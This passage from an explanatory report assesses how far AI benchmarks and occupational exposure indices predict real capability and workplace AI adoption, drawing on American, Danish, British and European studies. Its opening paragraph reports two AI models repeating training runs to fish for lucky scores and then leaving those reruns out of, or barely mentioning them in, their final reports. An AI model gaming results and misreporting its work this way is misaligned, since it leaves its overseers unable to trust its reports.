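Both models nevertheless reported success. They repeated almost identical training runs, which gave them more chances of getting a good score by luck, like rolling a die ten times and reporting only the highest number. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). Its final report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. Someone who read only the reports would have greatly overestimated what the models had done.

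Epoch then tried newer models that had probably seen the human paper during training. GPT-6 Astra did best by rebuilding part of the published method without saying so, but it still fell short of the original result. This suggests that the difficulty lies in carrying out an idea as well as in having one.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a separate 2026 study, found a similar split. The researchers gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents completed all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions. A high coding score was therefore good evidence that agents could do the engineering in a research project, but poor evidence that they could answer its research questions.

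These studies are small, and Epoch's test is demanding because it compares a few attempts by AI with one human idea that succeeded, when many human ideas fail and never become papers. Owen and Bye also say that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. Their test is useful only briefly, because once new models have been trained on the paper, it no longer shows whether they could have come up with the idea themselves.

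### When scores rise together

A defender of benchmarks could accept all of these problems and still argue that the scores are informative, because a model that does better on one benchmark usually does better on many others, including tests that seem to have little in common. If so, the scores reflect something general about the models. Combined scales such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Clark describes as drawing on more than 40 benchmarks, are based on this reasoning.

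OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fits this pattern:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Using a computer (OSWorld 2.0) | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| Working at a command line (Terminal-Bench 4.0) | 37.3% | 57.9% |
| Software engineering (DeepSWE) | 72.7% | 74.1% |
| Health questions (HealthBench Professional) | 60.5% | 63.4% |

The newer model scores higher on all four tests, though the gain varies from 1.4 to 20.6 points. A company launching a product also has a reason to pick tests that make it look good.

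Better evidence comes from outside the companies. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) examined whether AI improves suddenly at a few kinds of task or gradually at many, using more than 6,000 text-based tasks from O\*NET and over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers. It found little sign of sudden jumps and a great deal of broad, gradual improvement. The sample contains only tasks that a language model could attempt in writing, so it can't show whether the same holds for the freelancers' animations and 3D models.

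Clark considers SWE-bench a reliable proxy for general coding ability. He says that most of the people he meets at leading AI companies and around Silicon Valley now write all their code through AI systems. These people are not typical, and using AI to write code is different from leaving the work to it. Still, anyone who saw the scores rise from 2% to over 90% and expected programming to change a great deal was right. METR also says that its results do not mean benchmarks are uninformative.

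A benchmark's description is a weaker guide to whether AI can do a particular job to a particular standard. Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, along with roughly the information a new employee would get. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that none could reliably meet Epoch's standards. The best models did well on coding and data analysis but worse at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise with newer models. None met the standard for an Epoch employee, including the top two on Epoch's own combined scale.

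The argument helps an index built from descriptions even less, because the information is in the scores. SWE-bench had the same description when the best model solved 2% of its problems as when models had solved almost all of them. An index can benefit from scores that move together only if it includes the scores and their dates, as the dynamic index by Engberg and his co-authors does.

Even then, a general improvement can't show which occupations AI will affect most, because their ranking still depends mainly on the ratings that link benchmarks to jobs. To rank occupations, an index needs data on where AI is much better at one kind of work than another. In February 2026, the best AI systems matched professionals on 74% of GDPval's mostly written tasks but on 4% of the freelance projects. Researchers learned this by having people compare the work.

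## What changes when people or language models rate job tasks directly?

Having professionals judge finished work is slow and expensive, and O\*NET lists almost 19,000 occupation-task pairs. It is much cheaper to show a rater a task description and ask whether AI could do the task or speed it up. This method has largely replaced patent matching for building exposure indices. Since 2023, the rater has often been a language model.

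### Suitability for machine learning

*What Can Machines Learn and What Does It Mean for Occupations* (Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock, 2018) used ratings from people on a crowdsourcing website. Seven people scored each of 2,069 work activities from O\*NET by answering 23 questions, and the researchers combined the answers into scores from 1 to 5 for 964 occupations. Concierges scored as highly suitable for machine learning, and massage therapists as barely suitable.

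The score concerns the task more than any particular AI system. One criterion was whether people could measure a task's inputs and outputs well enough for a machine to learn to produce the outputs from the inputs. Interpreting X-rays fits this well, because hospitals have many images paired with doctors' diagnoses. *Using Big Data to Understand the Workforce* (Brynjolfsson, 2020) also lists keeping patients sedated during a procedure among radiologists' tasks, and that fits badly. Most occupations contained some suitable tasks, but few if any consisted entirely of them.

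Every job mixes the two kinds of task, so the occupations received similar scores. In the version that Eloundou and her co-authors later used for comparison, half of 750 occupations scored between 2.84 and 3.12 on the five-point scale. Small changes in the raters' answers could therefore move an occupation far up or down the ranking.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors wrote that the rubric covered only technical feasibility and would need updating as machine learning advanced. It soon needed updating, because machine learning in 2018 mostly meant training a system on many examples of one task, while a chatbot can attempt tasks it wasn't specifically trained for. A task could therefore fail the 2018 criteria and still be easy for a current system.

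### Could a language model halve the time?

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, asked a more direct question, and the journal *Science* published a version of their study in 2024. Their raters gave each task one of three labels:

- E1 (direct exposure): a chatbot alone could cut the time a person needs by at least half, at equal quality.
- E2 (exposure through added software): a chatbot alone could not, but software that someone could build on top of it could.
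- E0 (no exposure): neither is true.

Equal quality means that whoever receives the work would not notice or care that AI had helped. The researchers call the 50% threshold somewhat arbitrary and say they chose it partly because it was easy for raters to interpret.

Each occupation gets three scores based on these labels. The score α is the share of tasks labelled E1, β is α plus half the share labelled E2, and ζ is α plus the whole share labelled E2. The table shows the calculation for an invented medical secretary with ten tasks.

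| Task | Label | α | β | ζ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft referral letters | E1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer routine emails | E1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Proofread patient leaflets | E1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Book appointments | E2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Update patient records | E2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Prepare bills | E2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Chase missing test results | E2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Greet patients | E0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open the post | E0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
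| Restock supplies | E0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | | **0.3** | **0.5** | **0.7** |

These scores are unweighted averages. For many of their results, Eloundou and her co-authors gave the tasks that O\*NET calls "core" twice the weight of those it calls "supplemental". If the last three tasks were supplemental and the rest core, the scores would rise to 0.35, 0.59 and 0.82.

If the secretary's ten tasks took equal time and a chatbot exactly halved the time for the three E1 tasks, the secretary would save 15% of the working day, so a β of 0.5 does not mean that AI could do half the job.

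The share of workers counted as exposed depends heavily on the choice of score. By the human ratings, 3% of American workers had more than half of their tasks exposed under α, but up to 49% had at least half exposed under ζ. The widely quoted figure of 19% uses β. Most of the difference depends on software that the raters imagined and that, in many cases, nobody had yet built.

### What the raters knew

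The human raters were the researchers and people OpenAI had employed to review its models' output. They knew what language models could do, but few had done the jobs they were rating. They also labelled mostly general work activities, usually without knowing which occupation each one belonged to. For example, online merchants and casino cashiers who change money both "execute sales or other financial transactions", but the merchant can do it entirely on a computer, while the cashier has to handle money in person.

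GPT-4 rated the same material but saw each task together with its occupation. It agreed with the human raters on whether a chatbot alone would be enough for 80.8% of tasks. Each gave the E1 label to only about 15% of tasks, so they would have agreed on about 75% by chance. The published figures imply that GPT-4 gave the label to only about a third of the tasks that people gave it to. Agreement on ζ was further above chance, at 82.1% compared with about 50%. This was partly by design, because the researchers had adjusted GPT-4's instructions to bring its answers closer to their own.

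The raters tended to have trouble rating tasks such as negotiating, where several people would have to change their habits before AI could help, and tasks where rules or custom call for human judgement. They were supposed to estimate whether AI could save time, but for these tasks that is hard to separate from whether people would allow AI to be used.

### Asking newer models

The labels can depend substantially on which model supplies them, not just on the task. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave three newer models the same rubric and tasks. The highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest, and agreement on the labels was as low as 57%.

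The disagreement also affected conclusions about the labour market. In Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, Yin and her co-authors used the scores to compare changes over time in US counties with more and less exposed work. The estimated effect ranged from significantly negative to positive but insignificant, depending on which model had rated the tasks. They argue that the models may disagree because "exposure" is unclear. It could mean that AI can do part of a task, that productivity will rise or that jobs will disappear.

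In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result for people who only need a ranking. They had nine models from three companies rate 44 general tasks, such as writing long documents, in each of 25 groups of occupations. They weighted the ratings by how important British workers said each task was in their jobs. Unlike Eloundou and her co-authors, they asked whether AI could cut the time a task takes by at least 25%, and had each model assign a probability to each label instead of choosing one.

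The models that Henseke and colleagues compared ranked jobs similarly by exposure, with pairwise rank correlations from 0.74 to 0.92, but gave very different estimates of how many jobs were highly exposed. The share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 was less than 0.1% with one model and 38% with another.

Raising the threshold had a similar effect. When the researchers asked one model about saving half the time instead of a quarter, the share of jobs above 0.5 fell from 29% to 4%, but the two orderings of workers still had a rank correlation of 0.91.

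They also changed one thing at a time and measured how well a single rating reproduced the order of the tasks. A reliability of 1 would mean that it reproduced the order perfectly.

| What changed | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Nothing but chance (GPT-4o, run again) | 0.891 |
| Wording of the instructions | 0.845 |
| Version of OpenAI's model | 0.841 |
| Company that made the model | 0.756 |
| Version of Google's model | 0.745 |

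Replacing one Google model with another changed the ranking of occupations about as much as switching to another company's model. Updating an index with the latest version of the same model could therefore change where occupations rank for reasons unrelated to AI's progress at those jobs.

Averaging the nine models raised the reliability from 0.75 to 0.96, by a slightly stricter measure that also counts differences in level. But averaging removes only errors that differ between models. All nine were probably trained on many of the same articles about which jobs AI will change. If those articles are wrong about paralegals, for example, all nine models may make the same mistake. Henseke and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect such a shared error, however many models they add.

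### The test against reported use in Britain

The British survey also asked workers whether they used software with AI, so the researchers could check the ratings against reported use. If you picked at random one worker who reported using AI and one who didn't, the index would give the AI user the higher score about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Reported use also grew in jobs that scored high on the index. Between late 2023 and the first half of 2024, use rose from 31% to 47% in the most exposed fifth of jobs, after adjusting for workers' age, education and similar characteristics. In the least exposed fifth, it went from 9% to 7%, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

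Some of the association between exposure and AI use reflects computer work in general. Henseke and colleagues found that, within the same broad class of occupation, workers at the 75th percentile of exposure were 23 percentage points more likely to use AI than those at the 25th. The gap fell to 15 points after they accounted for workers' use of other workplace technology. The index did not predict the use of automated machinery, which is reassuring because it is meant to measure exposure to language models.

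The result is good evidence that the ratings contain information about who uses AI, but it isn't a successful forecast, because the nine models came out between 2024 and 2026, during or after the survey. The later models could have been trained on text about who was using AI. The researchers checked for this by testing whether newer models gave higher ratings to the tasks that people most often brought to the Claude assistant. They found a significant shift in only one of six comparisons, between two of Google's models, and couldn't tell whether the newer model had learned about usage or was simply better at assessing the work. Comparing the 2018 to 2023 indices with later surveys in the United States and Denmark is a fairer test of forecasting.

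### Agreement between indices

Henseke and colleagues also compared their index with older ones.

| Older index | Rank correlation with the nine-model index |
|---|---|
| Webb, robot patents | −0.47 |
| Webb, software patents | −0.01 |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, suitability for machine learning | 0.21 |
| Webb, AI patents | 0.31 |
| Eloundou and colleagues, GPT-4 ratings | 0.75 |
| Eloundou and colleagues, human ratings | 0.76 |
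| Felten and colleagues, 2021 index | 0.80 |

The ratings have little in common with the patent index, even though both are meant to measure exposure to AI. They are much closer to the 2021 index by Felten and his co-authors. That index came out before ChatGPT and was not based on tasks, but it also consists of people's judgements.

A correlation of 0.80 could mean that both indices are right about AI, or that both mainly separate office work from manual work. The second explanation deserves weight because the Engberg team found that an occupation's general demands account for most of the 2021 index. Almost anyone could predict that a language model would help an editor more than a roofer, so a forecaster would learn more from an index that could separate editors from accountants.

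The newer models' ratings correlate almost equally with the human and GPT-4 ratings, so they don't agree with the older scores only because a language model produced both. The agreement could still come from shared beliefs about AI, since human raters read about AI too.

Despite this agreement, the new index appears to add information. When Henseke and colleagues added nine older measures to their comparison with reported AI use, the association fell from 23 points to 15.

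### Making the rater look at evidence

Luca Mouchel, Pierre Bouquet and Yossi Sheffi think the problem is asking a model to answer from memory, and they call for inspectable evidence in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*. A "prior" here is the answer a model would give about a task before anyone shows it evidence.

They built a system that searches more than 34,000 news articles and 19,000 research abstracts for passages relevant to each task. A language model reads these passages, along with survey data about the job, such as how often it involves talking face to face, before choosing a label. They also updated the rubric to describe a 2026 AI agent that can use a browser and office software.

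The evidence made the labels much more consistent. When the setting that controls how random a model's answers are was changed, more than 20% of the labels changed without the evidence, compared with less than 1.6% with it. This doesn't show that the labels were more accurate, because a model that reads the same misleading article every time will also give consistent answers.

To test accuracy, the researchers took 200 tasks on which the two methods disagreed and showed five people both labels without saying which was which. A majority preferred the label based on evidence for 70% of the tasks and the other label for 24%. But the five were the authors and members of their research group, and they often disagreed with one another (kappa of 0.36). The new occupation scores also matched observed use of Claude somewhat better, with correlations 3.5% to 9.2% higher.

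According to the paper, no true exposure labels exist to check against, and news coverage is thin for many physical jobs, so the model has to rely on prior knowledge for those. The news and abstracts are also writing about AI, and some of it is promotional. But readers can see which article led to a label, which they couldn't do with GPT-4's ratings in 2023.

The same team's larger follow-up study weakens part of the original case. Mouchel and colleagues used seven models and tested the effect of removing the evidence, the survey data and the detailed instructions all at once. Including this material lowered the average task score from 0.47 to 0.31, but it didn't make the models better at ranking tasks that people use Claude for above tasks that they don't. It also made them slightly worse at telling physical tasks from other tasks. The researchers no longer treat side-by-side judgements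 of labels as evidence, because they had selected the cases by hand.

The follow-up's scores had a rank correlation of 0.70 with Claude use across occupations, the same as GPT-4's 2023 scores. But this comparison favours the older scores, because Anthropic's measure counts a task as used only if GPT-4 had rated it as exposed in 2023. If people use Claude for a task that GPT-4 had rated as unexposed, a newer index that rates the task correctly gets no credit for it. Among the tasks that GPT-4 had rated as exposed, its scores were barely better than chance at identifying the ones people used Claude for, and the new models' scores were clearly better.

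The number of workers counted as exposed still depends mainly on how much credit is given to tasks that need added software. The table shows how many millions of American workers are in occupations that score above 0.5. The E2 label here includes tasks that require AI to handle images.

| Weight on E2 tasks | GPT-4 labels from 2023 | Labels from 2026, with evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 |
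| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 |

Exposure looks more than twice as common under the newer labels as under the older ones if E2 gets no weight, but a third less common if E2 gets full weight. Mouchel and colleagues say that no data can settle which weight is right, because choosing one means deciding how much software that hasn't been built yet should count today.

### Forecast, measurement or dated opinion?

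An E1 label is an opinion about something that researchers could measure. A clinic could test the label for a particular chatbot by timing its secretaries with and without it and comparing the letters. Researchers have already had workers evaluate AI on thousands of O\*NET tasks, so some evidence for checking E1 labels exists. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* is therefore too pessimistic about these labels when it argues that nobody can know whether current exposure scores are correct because there is not yet evidence to compare them with. But most people do use the scores without any such check.

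An E2 label is closer to a forecast, because it means that someone could build software that halves the time a task takes. But it includes no date or probability, and Eloundou and her co-authors state that they make no predictions about when such software will be developed or adopted. This makes the label almost impossible to refute, because if nobody has built a good appointment-booking system by 2026, somebody still could in 2027.

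Ratings repeated every year are hard to read as a record of progress because the rater usually changes along with the technology. Mouchel and colleagues point out that their labels differ from the 2023 ones in the rubric, the models and the instructions, so the gap can't be attributed to better AI. Henseke and colleagues kept the tasks and the rubric the same and changed only the rater. The average exposure of British jobs was 0.40 when rated by Gemini 1.5 Pro, 0.38 by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.29 by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Treating those averages as a measure of capability would imply that AI had become less useful with each new model.

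## How well did earlier indices predict who would use AI?

Researchers built the indices between 2018 and 2023, before anyone could know who would report using AI at work in 2025. If an index's ranking of occupations matches those later reports, the index correctly predicted something about AI use. But the reports measure adoption, so they are only indirect evidence of what AI could do in those jobs.

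Two studies have compared several of these indices with later AI use, one across American occupations and the other across Danish firms. Their findings partly conflict on which indices predicted that use well.

### What the American survey asked

Bick and colleagues asked their questions in the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of US adults aged 18 to 64. They could identify the occupations of 13,920 workers across four waves from August 2025 to May 2026.

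Each worker typed in a job title, and the survey suggested matches from a list of more than 40,000. About 40% of workers accepted one. The others chose from the five occupations that a program ranked as most likely, based on their job title and industry. About 4% of all workers said none of the five fitted, and the researchers left them out.

The questions about AI began with a definition of generative AI that gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples. Workers then answered yes or no to "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" In May 2026, 45% said yes. Over the four waves, adoption ranged from 5.3% among animal caretakers to 87.3% among computer and information research scientists.

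The researchers showed each worker the ten O\*NET work activities most important to their occupation. Workers ticked the ones they did, 4.7 on average, and those who used AI then ticked the ones it regularly helped with. A list of ten leaves out part of most jobs, but the researchers always know which occupation a task belongs to.

The respondents belong to a commercial panel that pays them to take part, so they aren't a random sample of Americans. Bick and colleagues weighted the answers to match government figures on characteristics such as age, education and occupation. They treat their adoption rates as a lower bound, because people may not notice AI built into other software.

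The ranking of occupations seems reliable. Among occupations with at least ten respondents in every wave, adoption in November 2025 had a correlation of about 0.8 with adoption in each of the other waves. If any two waves agree that well, the four combined have a reliability of about 0.94 by a standard formula. A perfect index could therefore have explained more than 90% of the variation among these occupations. Estimates for smaller occupations are much less precise. The comparison with the indices included occupations with as few as 20 respondents, and at that size an adoption rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 22 points either way. But small occupations had less influence on the results because the researchers gave larger ones more weight.

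### How well the indices ranked occupations

| Index | Correlation with adoption | Variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Felten and colleagues, 2021 | 0.727 | 0.529 |
| Eloundou and colleagues, ζ | 0.704 | 0.496 |
| Eloundou and colleagues, β | 0.634 | 0.402 |
| Webb, AI patents | 0.477 | 0.228 |
| Eloundou and colleagues, α | 0.212 | 0.045 |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2018 | 0.077 | 0.006 |

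In their introduction, Bick and colleagues write that exposure scores explain between 5% and 53% of the variation in AI use across occupations. That range leaves out the 2018 index by Brynjolfsson and his co-authors, which explained 0.6%.

Felten, Raj and Seamans published their 2021 index before ChatGPT existed, yet it accounted for about half of the differences in the use of generative AI four to five years later. The ζ score from *GPTs are GPTs* accounted for almost as much. These results suggest that such indices record more than writing about AI.

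The gap between the top two is too small to matter. The November 2026 version of *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, by Dominski, Boes and Lee, repeated the comparison on the same survey with 141 occupations. This time ζ came out ahead, with an R² of 0.54, compared with 0.48 for a 2023 version of the Felten index that counts only language modelling. The R² for ζ differs by about 0.04 between the two papers, presumably because they matched and weighted the occupations slightly differently.

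More surprisingly, ζ, which gives full credit for added software that the raters only imagined, did much better than α, which counts only what a chatbot alone could speed up. Bick and colleagues find the same order when they compare tasks instead of occupations, with an R² of 0.065 for α, 0.338 for β and 0.439 for ζ.

The raters may have correctly foreseen what developers would build around chatbots by 2025. Alternatively, ζ may predict AI use mainly because it separates computer work from manual work, since almost any task that people do on a computer could benefit from some imaginable software. The survey can't show which explanation is right.

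The 2018 index's failure is easier to explain, because its raters had an earlier kind of machine learning in mind. Dominski, Boes and Lee found much the same when they had language models rate tasks for exposure to machine learning as it stood before generative AI. Those ratings explained none of the variation in generative AI use.

An index based on older technology can still predict well, though. The 2021 index also predates chatbots, yet it ranked occupations roughly correctly. The difference probably lies in how each index links AI to occupations. Felten and his co-authors made that link through general abilities such as written comprehension, and the people who need those abilities at work turned out to be the ones who use chatbots.

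The indices may predict AI use less well elsewhere. *Beyond Exposure* (2026), by Lindenlaub and colleagues, reports only a weak relationship between prominent exposure measures and AI use in a German survey.

### Predicting individual workers

The same scores are far less useful for predicting whether a particular person uses AI. Across individual workers in the American survey, R² was 0.086 for the 2021 index and 0.081 for ζ.

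Much of this drop is arithmetic. Suppose there are only two occupations, equally large, with adoption rates of 30% and 60%. An index that predicted both rates exactly would have an R² of 1 across occupations but only 0.09 across workers, because it would give the same prediction to everyone in an occupation even though only some of them use AI.

Bick and colleagues measured this limit directly by predicting each worker's use from the average for that worker's occupation. The R² was 0.176, after an adjustment for the number of occupations. No score that is the same for everyone in an occupation could do much better. The two indices therefore explained slightly less than half of the variation that an occupational index could explain, consistent with their results across occupations.

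The rest of the variation is between people with the same job. Only about one occupation in six has an adoption rate above 70%, and about 40% of occupations have a rate between 20% and 50%. Among workers who did at least two tasks, the task explained only 11% of the variation in whether a worker used AI for it. Adding a separate average for each person raised this to 44%, so some people use AI for many of their tasks and others for few or none.

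This limit matters to anyone who uses an index to advise individuals. A high score for paralegals may predict AI use reasonably well for paralegals as a group but poorly for a given paralegal.

### The Danish firms

*Who Adopts AI?* (Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, 2026) tested five indices on private firms with at least five employees. Statistics Denmark surveyed the firms in 2023 and 2024 and linked their answers to official records on their employees. About a fifth of the firms it approached responded.

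For the test, the researchers calculated the exposure of 2,799 firms from each firm's mix of occupations in 2015. They chose an early year so that AI could not already have changed whom the firms employed. A firm counted as using AI if it reported machine learning, natural language processing, machine vision or voice recognition. Firms that didn't know counted as not using it. In the survey as a whole, 23% of respondents didn't know.

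The researchers then compared firms in the same sector and province. They also adjusted for size, revenue, age, foreign ownership, trade, the share of blue-collar workers, and exposure to software and robots, as measured by Webb's other two indices. In the table, a coefficient of 0.089 means a firm with exposure one standard deviation higher was 8.9 percentage points more likely to use AI. Standard errors are in brackets, and the intervals are calculated from them.

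| Index | AI use: coefficient | 95% interval, in points | AI use: R² | Robot use: coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webb | 0.007 (0.020) | −3.2 to 4.6 | 0.208 | 0.005 (0.020) |
| Felten and colleagues, 2018 | −0.028 (0.018) | −6.3 to 0.7 | 0.210 | −0.050 (0.018) |
| Felten and colleagues, 2021 | 0.069 (0.038) | −0.5 to 14.3 | 0.211 | −0.033 (0.037) |
| Eloundou and colleagues | 0.038 (0.026) | −1.3 to 8.9 | 0.210 | −0.008 (0.026) |
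| Engberg and colleagues | 0.089 (0.032) | 2.6 to 15.2 | 0.214 | 0.030 (0.032) |

Only the index by Engberg and colleagues has an interval entirely above zero. Pulito and colleagues conclude that measures based on benchmarks predict adoption better than those based on patents or focused on language models.

The interval for the Engberg index overlaps with those for Webb, Eloundou and the 2021 Felten index, so the data don't clearly separate it from them. The R² is between 0.208 and 0.214 whichever index the researchers use. Nearly all of that comes from the sector, the province and the other adjustments, so even the best index adds very little to a prediction of which firms use AI.

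Another problem with the benchmark explanation is that the 2018 Felten index, which used benchmark scores most directly, has the lowest coefficient, while the 2021 index, which contains no scores, did better. The two indices score occupations almost identically, yet in Denmark one has a negative coefficient and the other a positive one. The adjustments presumably remove most of what the indices share, such as the difference between office and manual work. The coefficients then depend on the small part in which the indices differ, which makes them an unreliable basis for ranking the methods.

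Pulito and colleagues also tested the winning index in a different form, using the growth in its scores between 2015 and 2022, while the other indices have one fixed score per occupation. It came out in 2024, after the first wave of the survey, so its success is not a forecast in the way the 2021 index's success in America is. Pulito, Schroeder and Lodefalk, three of the Danish study's four authors, had also helped to build the winning index. That doesn't make the result wrong, but it would be more convincing if researchers with no stake in any of the indices repeated the test.

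The outcome leaves out generative AI, which about half of the firms in the 2024 wave said they used. This puts the scores from *GPTs are GPTs* at a disadvantage, because they were designed for language models. The omission could change the order of the indices, because the study links the older technologies to firms with many university graduates in science and engineering, and generative AI to firms with many graduates in other subjects.

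Pulito and colleagues repeated the test with robots to see whether the indices simply pick out firms that like new technology. They report that the indices did not predict robot use. This is mostly right, but the 2018 Felten index had a clearly negative coefficient, so firms with high scores on it were less likely to have robots. A third test covered a broader group of technologies, including robots, self-service kiosks and automated storage. In that test, the Engberg index had a coefficient of 0.041 with a standard error of 0.029, which is compatible with no relationship but also with one nearly as strong as for AI.

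### Why Webb's index did better in America

Webb's patent index explained 23% of the variation in AI use across American occupations, but it had almost no relationship with AI use among Danish firms. The most likely reason is that the American figure is a plain correlation, so it includes the effect of anything that happens to go with AI use, such as the index ranking chemical engineers above cleaners. The Danish test compares one engineering firm with another and adjusts for how many manual workers each employs, so the difference between engineers and cleaners has little effect on the result. It also adjusts for Webb's software and robot scores, which he built with the same method and task descriptions.

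The studies also measure use differently. In America each worker reports on their own job, while in Denmark a firm counts as a user if it has any of the four technologies anywhere. A cleaning company with two hundred cleaners and one analyst who uses machine learning counts the same as a company where everyone uses it, though the analyst barely affects the company's average exposure. Counting firms this way probably weakens the results for all five indices.

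The kind of AI in use can't easily explain the gap, because it should have helped Webb's index in Denmark. The patents he used were much closer to machine learning and machine vision than to the chatbots that Americans were using in 2025. But his index did better in the American survey, which suggests that its success there came less from matching particular inventions with particular tasks than from ranking skilled jobs highly. Running both kinds of comparison on the same data would show how much each difference matters.

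### The World Bank's case for the indices

The World Bank's *From predictions to practice* is much more positive. It calls exposure indices "remarkably accurate predictors of real-world AI adoption" and tells policymakers that "exposure indices work".

The World Bank's economists used a sample of conversations with Claude from one week in November 2025, which Anthropic had sorted by O\*NET task, and linked the tasks to occupations. Occupations with higher exposure generally had higher use, and very few combined high exposure with low use or the reverse. Managers were an exception, with high exposure but relatively low use. The economists suggest that managers may worry about privacy, lack time to experiment, or work in places where delegating to AI isn't yet normal.

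Sorting occupations into high and low is a lenient test, since an index that only separated office work from manual work would probably pass. The larger problem is that nobody asked the users their occupations. Bick and colleagues describe an economics professor who asks a chatbot to help analyse data for a research project. In O\*NET, this belongs under researching topics in the professor's field. A program working only from the conversation may classify it as analysing data, which O\*NET does not list among an economics professor's tasks. The professor's use of AI then counts towards other occupations.

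Bick and colleagues compared their survey with an earlier release of Claude data, from March 2025. The two sources' shares of AI use by task had a correlation of only 0.34. Designing computer systems made up 16.7% of use in the Claude data and 2.0% in the survey. Claude's users aren't typical workers, which may explain some of the gap, but Bick and colleagues think a central cause is how the conversations were sorted. They conclude that occupational figures built in this way are likely to be inaccurate.

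This could explain why so little of the Claude data looks like managers' work. In the American survey, 79.7% of chief executives used generative AI for work, one of the highest rates of any occupation. Directing an organisation's operations had the largest share of AI use of any task in the survey, at 4.1%, but made up only 0.2% of the Claude data. If a manager asks Claude to improve a report, the conversation looks like editing, so the program may assign managers' use of AI to other occupations.

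The World Bank is still right that exposure and use go together. The index it names as an example, published in 2021 by Felten and his co-authors, also came first in the American survey. But the Bank tells policymakers they can use such indices to gauge which workers face the greatest impact on their jobs, and neither the Claude data nor the survey measures that. Dominski, Boes and Lee found no significant overall loss of American jobs between early 2023 and early 2026 in the occupations whose exposure had risen most. The number of workers under 30 in those occupations did fall, by about 8% for each standard deviation by which exposure had risen, but the researchers do not claim that AI caused the fall.

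### Would education, pay or computer use do as well?

In 2021, a forecaster could have guessed without an index that the first workers to use AI would be well-paid graduates who work at computers. An index is useful only if it predicts better than that guess.

Increases in AI exposure overlap heavily with education, pay and type of occupation. Dominski, Boes and Lee used their own ratings to sort occupations by how much their exposure had risen since before generative AI. In the bottom quarter, 11% of workers had a bachelor's degree and the average wage was about $21 an hour. In the top quarter, 63% had a degree and the average wage was about $46. Which of 22 broad groups an occupation belongs to, such as construction or computing, accounts for three quarters of the variation in their measure.

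The direct test would compare the indices with the share of graduates, or average pay, as predictors of adoption. The two analyses of the American survey compared exposure scores only with one another. Dominski, Boes and Lee list the share of graduates and adoption for nine of the occupations whose exposure rose most or least. Across those nine, adoption has a correlation of 0.89 with the share of graduates and 0.83 with the rise in exposure. Nine occupations are far too few to settle the question, and choosing extreme cases inflates both correlations. But exposure has no visible advantage over the share of graduates, even though the researchers chose the occupations by exposure.

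They argue that the rise in exposure is a better measure than its level, because the level reflects lasting features of a job that are associated with education and earnings. The rise predicts adoption better, with an R² of 0.51 compared with 0.32 for the latest level. But the share of graduates climbs steeply with the rise in exposure, so using the rise can't have removed the influence of education. The result also isn't a forecast, because the ratings come from recent language models, which may have been trained on text about who uses AI.

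The best test of simple alternatives is *From Exposure to Adoption*, which covers about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries. In face-to-face interviews in 2024, 12% of them said they used generative AI or something like it at work. Golo Henseke, also the first author of the study with nine AI raters, scored each occupation using language models' ratings of its tasks. In the least exposed fifth of the workforce, 1.5% used AI, compared with nearly a quarter in the most exposed fifth.

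Henseke then checked how much of the relationship remained as he took more facts about the workers into account.

| Workers compared are alike in | Extra AI use for one standard deviation more exposure |
|---|---|
| Country, age, sex and whether born abroad | 10.1 points |
| Also education, seniority and computer use | 6.6 points |
| Also employment status, workplace size and industry | 4.9 points |

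Education, seniority and computer use together account for about a third of the original relationship, and the full set of facts accounts for about half. The remaining half is still well above what chance would produce. An occupation's exposure therefore gives a forecaster some information beyond a worker's education, computer use and industry, but the first figure in the table overstates that contribution by a factor of about two.

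The last row may be too strict a test. If a job scores high because people do its tasks on a computer, computer use is part of what makes AI useful there, and removing its effect also removes some of what the index should measure. This matters more for explaining why people use AI than for predicting who will, because a forecaster who already has figures on computer use needs the index less, whatever the reason. Henseke's scores are also newer than the indices in the American comparison, though he found the same pattern with the human ratings from *GPTs are GPTs*.

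The nine-model index gave a similar result in Britain, where accounting for other workplace technology removed about a third of the gap in AI use. Henseke and colleagues cite Lambert and Schindler's argument that exposure scores do not isolate susceptibility to AI, because the scores are also linked to other software and remote work. The British and European figures suggest that this argument is partly right.

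In the Danish study, Pulito and colleagues asked firms how much of their information, from personnel files to customer feedback, they kept in digital form. Firms one standard deviation higher on this measure were 8 to 10 points more likely to use the older kinds of AI, about the same as the 8.9 points for the best exposure index, though the two figures come from different calculations. Firms answered the question about digital records in the same survey as the one about AI, so their answers wouldn't have been available in advance. The test of the indices did not adjust for digital records or workers' education, both of which are associated with AI use elsewhere in the study. If it had, the Engberg index might have predicted AI use less well.

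## If few people use AI for a task, was the index wrong about what AI can do?

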